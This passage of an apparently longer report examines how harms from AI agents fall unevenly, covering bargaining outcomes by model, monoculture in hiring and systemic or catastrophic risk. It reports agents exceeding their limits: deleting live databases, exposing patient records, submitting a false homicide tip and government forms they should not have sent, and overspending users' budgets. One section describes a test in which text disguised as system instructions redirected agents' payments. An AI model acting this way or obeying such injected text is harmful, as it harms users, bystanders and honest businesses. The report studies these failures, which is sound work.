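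A customer can lose at the first step by not mentioning a requirement that a waiter would have asked about. She can also lose when the agent searches for businesses. When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices worse still. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, so the others had no chance of a sale.

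Businesses can also cheat in their descriptions. The researchers planted fake awards, invented reviews, and text disguised as system instructions telling the customer's agent to choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the restaurant that used them. Honest restaurants then lose sales, and customers may get worse meals.

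The most consistent bias was toward the first proposal to arrive, which every model chose between 60% and 100% of the time. The models hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant owner who answers messages between orders would lose to a chain whose software replies in a second, even if her food was better and cheaper. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait for more offers.

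### Stronger and weaker bargainers

An agent can also agree to a bad price at the payment step. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over real electronic devices, cars and properties. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o. The buyer's agent had a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

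The researchers measured what a weaker agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they tested. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. The table shows five of the seven pairings.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
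| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |

The average payment was about $1.4 million, so house prices largely determine the figures in the last column. The discounts better reflect an ordinary purchase. A buyer using GPT-3.5 got about half the discount of a buyer using DeepSeek-R1.

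Sellers with weak agents lost far more, and the table understates their losses because it shows revenue, not profit. If a shop pays €80 for an item that retails for €100, then at the discounts in the table DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to another strong agent for about €94, a profit of €14. GPT-3.5 would sell it for about €83, a profit of €3. In this experiment, a small shop is worst off when it uses a cheap agent and its customers have good ones.

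The seller's choice of model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. Paying for a better agent might therefore help a shopper only a little but a shop a lot.

Other errors depended on how much money the user had. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its budget about 12% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 6% and DeepSeek-R1 less than 2%. No agent exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so all these breaches would affect users who could not afford the item at that price. When budgets were generous, weaker agents told the seller how much they could spend, the seller raised its price, and some agents then paid more than the retail price.

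Zhu and colleagues also found that agents won discounts nearly nine points larger on the tightest budgets than on the most generous ones. Part of the gap may arise simply because a buyer with €80 cannot properly agree to pay €95.

### A trial with real belongings

Simulated buyers can't be disappointed, so tests with them don't show whether people notice a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 of the company's employees had $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised and bargained in the office's messaging system for a week without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

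The researchers ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

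People hardly noticed the difference. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

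The fairness averages are weaker evidence than they look, because complaints in opposite directions would cancel out if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller. The employees also rated their satisfaction with each deal, which avoids this problem, and those ratings showed no significant difference either. A more serious limitation is that only one run was real and everyone in it had Opus, so nobody actually lost money because of a weaker agent. People might look harder at a deal that left them $27 poorer. The participants were also volunteers spending the company's money among colleagues.

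Still, people probably won't notice when a weaker agent gets them a worse deal. A seller, for example, sees the $38 she received but not the $65 a better agent would have got.

### Skill at giving instructions

The model may matter less than the person who instructs it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used car. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each deal divided up to $4,000 between them. Everyone had the same goal and earned a larger bonus for a larger share.

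The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining directly. The characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about the writers. The content of the instructions explained about 63%. Some patterns by gender and personality were the reverse of those in direct bargaining. Better models made little difference. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

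Anthropic found the opposite on both points. In its trial, the model mattered and telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not help. This may be because the employees did not write their agents' instructions. Anthropic prepared them from interviews that Claude conducted, which could have evened out differences in skill. If skill matters whenever people write their own instructions, giving everyone the same model would not close the gap. People who started using AI early would probably keep the advantage that Anthropic's data on successful conversations suggest they already have.

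### A new gap, or an adviser for people who never had one

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that agents could divide people by whether they have one, how good it is, and how many they have. They think this differs from earlier gaps in access to computers and the internet because an agent is more a delegate than a tool. Someone who can afford a hundred agents is more like an employer than a person with a faster laptop. Agents also compete directly, so a tenant who reads advertisements after work may be up against another applicant's agents, which apply for every suitable flat within seconds.

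Their paper adds that people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents. If its agent stops working, a company can call its accountant, but someone who relies on an agent to claim housing benefit may miss the deadline.

Sharp and colleagues also present the opposing case, that a cheap agent that fills in forms, finds unclaimed benefits and compares prices could give less wealthy people some of the help that rich people already pay lawyers, accountants and brokers to provide. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that well-equipped agents will probably beat poorly equipped ones, but argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

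This optimism has some experimental support. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of paid participants first negotiated an agreement themselves. An AI system then asked both what they wanted and proposed a new agreement, which they could accept or reject. Outcomes improved, but the system worked for both sides and looked for changes that would benefit each of them. It resembles a mediator more than a lawyer, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a tenant's cheap agent faces a landlord's expensive one.

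According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), automation in business purchasing lets companies bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time, and it spreads both gains and systematic errors across many deals. A small supplier might get better terms than a standard contract offers, or might have to haggle with software for the first time.

Whether cheap agents help people therefore depends on how the other side responds. In a hypothetical example, a shop sells a fridge at a fixed price of €1,000. It then starts to bargain through DeepSeek-R1, and customers get the average discounts that Zhu and colleagues measured.

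| Invented example | List price stays at €1,000 | List price rises to €1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with no agent | €1,000 | €1,050 |
| Customer with GPT-3.5 | €970 | €1,019 |
| Customer with DeepSeek-R1 | €939 | €986 |

If the list price stays the same, both agents save their users money, though the strong agent saves more. If the shop raises its list price because it expects to haggle, the customer with the strong agent still pays less than when nobody had an agent, but the customer with the weak agent pays €19 more. Competition would limit this, because a rival shop could keep its fixed price of €1,000 and win customers with weak agents. It would work less well where people have little choice of seller, such as in a town with one landlord.

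Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might guarantee everyone a decent agent, an idea known as universal basic agency. This would help customers who have no agent, but giving customers better agents would help less if the shop's model affects the deal more than the customer's does. Others have proposed certifying agents so that each deals only with agents of similar ability. That would protect people with weak agents from the strongest bargainers, but it could also shut them out of the largest shops.

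### Who uses agents so far

These gaps are mostly still forecasts, because few people outside the software industry delegate much to agents. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools for software and other computing work made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. About 50% of downloads were in the United States, 20% in Western Europe and 5% in China.

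Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If losses followed downloads, their burden ratio would be about 12. This is probably too high, because the location data come from a site used mainly in Western countries and count downloads, not how often agents use the tools. But as with chatbots, people in richer countries are clearly more exposed.

Anthropic's data show a similar pattern in the kind of work agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude, and software engineering accounted for almost half. Anthropic also studied about 235,000 users of Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. They now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

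*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimated the adoption of AI agents by occupation from agent settings that people had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Adoption rose with wages, except in the occupations that require the most education. Whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks predicted adoption better than wages and education did together.

Ordinary consumers have been slower to adopt agents. Only 8% of American adults use them, according to a survey of 7,675 people reported in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026). *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping, and distrust was one reason.

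The next users may be less able to supervise an agent. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, found that experience with AI and pressure both predict which consumers are ready to hand over control first. Experienced people will probably know what to check, but people under pressure may have the least time to check the results, even though they may also have the most to gain from delegating.

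### Deleted files, leaked records and a false tip

Programmers and companies have suffered many of the first losses because they were the first to let agents act for them. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A deleted database mainly hurts the company that chose the agent, though its customers may suffer too. The exposed records belonged to patients, who had no say in whether anyone used an agent.

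Such accidents seem to be rare relative to the number of actions. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of actions came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% looked irreversible. But 0.8% of a million actions is about 8,000, and Claude made these classifications without seeing what happened afterwards. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Stein found that the share of tool use that changes something, instead of only reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

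Supervision also changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. Beginners who approve each step may be no safer if they don't understand what they are approving.

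The clearest bystander case came from a test on July 18, 2026, in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

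The tip did little damage because the police marked it as spam. They said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A more convincing tip could have taken detectives away from a real lead, raised a family's hopes or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. Most homicide victims in Philadelphia are Black, so false tips to this site would mainly affect Black families even if the software chose pages at random.

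### Noticing, objecting and recovering the loss

An agent's user is usually the person best placed to notice an obvious mistake, such as a wrong charge on her bank statement or a missing folder on her computer. Project Deal suggests that she is much less likely to notice a poor price.

She may also find it hard to undo the deal. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. A shop that sold a €900 television to an agent with a €700 budget can argue that the sale is valid. She would then have to seek the money from the company that supplied the agent, and that company's terms of service may limit what it owes her.

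Contract and consumer law still apply to agents that trade on people's behalf, so Anthropic goes too far when it writes that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had a written record of a single false statement and knew which company to claim against.

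Sharp and colleagues identify a harder problem, which is that existing law deals poorly with disadvantages that build up over many small deals, none of them clearly wrongful. Someone who overpays by 3% on everything she buys loses a good deal of money over a year, but no single purchase would be worth taking to court. Regulators could detect the pattern by comparing prices across thousands of customers, which no individual can do.

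Businesses on the other side of a deal generally have more ways to protect themselves. They keep records, and they can cancel orders and set price limits for their own agents. A sole trader who uses a cheap agent is in a position closer to a consumer's, but consumer law often does not protect people who are trading as a business.

Bystanders are in the weakest position because they often don't know that an agent was involved. The Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip that looked like an ordinary form submission. They learned that an AI model had sent it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic could trace the tip because the model was running in its own test. When a customer builds an agent on Claude,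 Anthropic generally sees separate actions and cannot reliably connect them into one session, so it might never find a similar mistake.

Bystanders are unlikely to be compensated even after they learn what happened. A few wasted hours of police time or a family's distress would rarely justify a lawsuit, and a claimant would have to show which of the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the user was at fault. When thousands of patients' records leak, the patients can sue together. For smaller harms, a more practical first step would be to make agents identify themselves and their operator whenever they submit a form, which would have allowed the police to contact Anthropic in July.

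## Failures of shared models and large-scale accidents

A false tip or a bad bargain from one agent affects only a few people, but thousands of organisations may use the same underlying model, and a fault in it can affect them all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed appointments because so many large organisations used the same product. The update was ordinary software, but many institutions now depend on a few general-purpose models in a similar way.

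### Three employers and one model

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to systems that share components, such as training data. They worried that the same people might fail everywhere, which they called outcome homogenization, and proposed a measure of it:

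$$\text{Homogenization} = \frac{\text{observed share of people who fail everywhere}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

Here *f* is the failure rate of each of the *k* systems, so the denominator is the share of people whom all *k* systems would fail if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means the systems fail independently.

Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of applicants are rejected by all three. If all three use one model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, they all reject the same 40%, and the measure is 40 / 6.4 = 6.25. An audit of any one employer would not detect the difference, since each still rejects 40%. The employers offer 180 interviews per 100 applicants in both cases, but independent decisions spread them across about 94 people, while the shared model gives three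 each to 60 people.

The effect on groups is less obvious. In the next example, group A makes up 20% of applicants, and each employer rejects 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, so the overall rejection rate is still 40%.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Burden ratio, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all three, independent decisions | 12.5% | 5.3% | 1.86 |
| Rejected by all three, one shared model | 50% | 37.5% | 1.25 |

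The shared model shuts out four times as many people in group A, but seven times as many in group B. Group A's burden ratio therefore falls even though its members fare much worse. Shared models can spread a harm to people whom earlier systems treated fairly well, without helping anyone already at a disadvantage.

### Evidence from before chatbots

Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict people's employment, income and health insurance from US census data. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two groups had nearly identical error rates. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how much failures overlapped. In one set of image tests, failures overlapped most among models that did not share a foundation model.

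The effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores were mostly close to 1. A person can therefore fail everywhere without belonging to any group an auditor would think to check.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial products that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one test of spoken digits, the products of Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they did on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. The pattern held on all 11 datasets.

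Improvements rarely fixed the items that all three companies' products got wrong. When one company's product improved, only about 10% of its corrections were on items that both rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have fixed. One Amazon update corrected 78 of these items and introduced errors on 78 others.

Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often. The doctors showed no significant difference by skin tone, but their failures overlapped more than the models' did on every skin tone. Switching from doctors to models might therefore make a second opinion more useful for everyone, though patients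 with dark skin might benefit least.

### How often different companies' models err together

Employers that choose different suppliers from their competitors may still end up with models that make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 freely downloadable models on a harder test, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

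*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. Three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the chances of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from an earlier study of different questions. The measure also exaggerates the similarity. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 50 percentage points too low whenever an event happened and 50 too high whenever it did not. Spiro found no sign that the models had changed the forecasts of experienced people on the same website, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

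Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. One of them also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong half the time, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 25% of the questions. They are instead both wrong on 41%, only because some questions are harder.

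When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that fall in a blind spot shared by every model would look hard. In the larger group of models, some agreement remained that depended on who built them, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of monoculture. They could not tell whether there was monoculture in the smaller group, which included the best-known commercial models.

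Several models may reject the same person because the models are related or because her case is hard. The effect on her is much the same, but buying from different suppliers helps only if the models are related. A case can also be hard for models and easy for people. All three guard models tested by Sabadin and colleagues barely beat chance at recognising hateful Hindi written in Latin letters, which native speakers recognised well.

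### What monoculture does to employers and applicants

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models, real résumés and real job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of them. That figure would have been about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

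When employers have to fill a fixed number of posts, a rejected applicant's place goes to somebody else, so a shared model changes who gets a job more than how many do. In a simulation with 60 applicants and 30 employers with one post each, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better under a shared model, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Applying to all 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. This smaller advantage from sending more applications would favour people with little time to apply, such as a carer who works full time.

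*Monoculture Robust Learning* attributes a less welcome result to related theory: the 2026 paper notes that monoculture makes outcomes especially variable for high-risk individuals.

Shared models can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can each do best by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet together make worse hires than if neither had adopted it. In an invented example using the Mallows model, one of the models of imperfect ranking they discuss, two firms in random order each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. A firm's own recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 59%.

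| Invented example | Average value of first hire | Average value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own recruiter | 71.4 | 52.7 | 124.1 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 73.3 | 50.0 | 123.3 |

The algorithm improves the first choice. But the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have reassessed the remaining candidates. Neither firm gains by being the only one to return to its own recruiter, since its average would fall from 61.7 to 61.5.

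The loss in this example is under 1%, which is consistent with a later result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare there. It measures the total quality of the match, so it would not show that every employer had rejected the same person.

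### Accidents that reach whole populations

Since the 2008 crisis, European financial law has defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, apply the idea to AI and distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models together. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A smaller model in critical infrastructure could do more damage, and they argue that discrimination by a widely used model can also be systemic.

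The accidents that worry safety researchers most could harm people who have never used AI. Someone might use a model to make a pathogen that starts a pandemic. Attackers might use AI agents to shut down electricity, water or payments across a region, a much larger version of the break-ins that rose in autumn 2026. Or people might permanently lose control of AI systems.

There is a serious argument that earlier algorithmic harms do little to predict who would suffer in a large-scale accident. A virus can spread without a lender or police department deciding who is exposed. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made a similar argument about industrial hazards in *Risk Society* (1986), writing that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". If an accident killed everyone, every group's burden ratio would be 1.

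Unless an accident kills everyone, equal exposure can still mean unequal loss. Suppose a disease infects everybody and kills 1% of people who have hospital care and 3% of those who do not, and each group is half the population. The burden ratios, each group's death rate divided by the overall rate, are 0.5 and 1.5. If the disease kills 60% and 80% instead, the ratios are 0.86 and 1.14. The argument from shared danger is therefore stronger for worse accidents and weakest for disasters of the size that people have already lived through.

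### Who died in the Covid-19 pandemic

The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without the pandemic. Lower-middle-income countries, such as India, have roughly two-fifths of the world's people but had 53% of these deaths, a burden ratio of about 1.3. High-income countries had 15%, close to their share of the population. Low-income countries had 4% of the deaths and about 9% of the population, the lowest ratio of any income group.

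Age explains much of the difference in Covid-19 death rates between rich and poor countries. The disease mostly killed old people, and poor countries have relatively few of them. Many poor countries also keep poor death records, so estimates of their death rates are uncertain. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that an infected 60-year-old was about twice as likely to die in a developing country as in a rich one, and pointed to limited access to health care as one reason. A young population would not protect poor countries from a pathogen that killed young adults. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and Christopher Murray and colleagues found in 2006 that its death rates had varied more than thirtyfold between places and that income explained much of the difference. They estimated that 96% of the deaths in a similar pandemic in 2004 would have been in the developing world.

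In the United States, we can check whether the groups that earlier systems treated badly also lost the most in the pandemic. The table compares the average credit scores that Bakker and colleagues found with provisional life expectancy estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Group in the United States | Average credit score, 2020 | Fall in life expectancy, 2019 to 2021 |
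|---|---|---|
| Asian | 745 | 2.1 years |
| White | 719 | 2.4 years |
| Hispanic | 670 | 4.2 years |
| Native American | 641 | 6.6 years |
| Black | 621 | 4.0 years |

Credit scores correctly separate the two groups that lost least from the three that lost most, but put those three in the wrong order. Part of the fall had other causes, including drug overdoses. As far as anyone knows, credit scoring caused none of these deaths. Poverty, crowded housing, jobs that people could not do from home and poor health care would have predicted the pattern at least as well. The pandemic supports the claim that the same groups suffer, but not that they suffer through the same mechanism.

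Financial crises show a similar pattern when losses are measured as a share of wealth, but not when they are measured in dollars. The Pew Research Center found that between 2005 and 2009, median household wealth fell by 66% among Hispanic Americans, 53% among Black Americans and 16% among white Americans. But the median fell by about $22,000 for white households, compared with $12,000 for Hispanic households and $6,000 for Black households, because Hispanic and Black households had much less to lose. An AI-driven crash that hit share prices but not homes could fall even more heavily on the rich in dollars.

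There is less evidence about the other accidents. In a long blackout, a family with savings can leave or buy a generator, while a patient who depends on an electric ventilator at home may have only hours to find another source of power. This suggests that losses would depend on income and health, though rich cities also rely more on electronic payments and automated supply chains than villages do. Loss of control over AI systems has no precedent to measure. Who suffered would depend on what the systems did, so any forecast that ranks the victims by income or race is a guess.

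### What experts expect

Current figures for AI catastrophes are based on judgement rather than observation. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. If companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks.

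| Risk, as judged by the experts | No further precautions | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so a "catastrophe" in these estimates could be a bad year for one industry. The categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added up. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, some had nominated themselves, and 79% of the panel lived in Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do.

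The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the same dangers but puts more emphasis on what is still unknown. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It leaves out bias, privacy and environmental harm, which the previous edition covered, in order to complement other assessments of those subjects. This choice is reasonable for a report on new dangers, but it separates the study of catastrophes from the study of who usually gets hurt.

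The report describes how unevenly AI is used, with rates probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An AI-assisted pandemic would reach those regions anyway, so many people there would face the danger without having benefited much from AI.

Saeri and colleagues came closer to asking who would be harmed. Their experts rated users and the public as highly vulnerable. They also rated 14 sectors, with information, finance and national security at the top and hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing near the bottom because they use less AI. These ratings may be a good guide to where a failure would start, but in a pandemic the people who die can work in other sectors. In California, deaths among working-age adults rose by 22% between March and October 2020, and deaths among food and agriculture workers rose by 39%.
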